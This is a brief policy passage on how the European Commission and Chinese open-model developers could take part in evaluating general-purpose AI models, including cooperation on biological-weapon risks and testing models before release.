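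The European Commission could help by using its power under the AI Act to evaluate general-purpose models. Cooperation with Chinese developers would be harder to arrange but very useful, since they publish most of the strongest open models. Amodei argues that limited cooperation on biological weapons may be possible because preventing them is in China's interest too. An evaluator can test Chinese models without an agreement once the weights are public, but it would need the developers' cooperation to test them before release.
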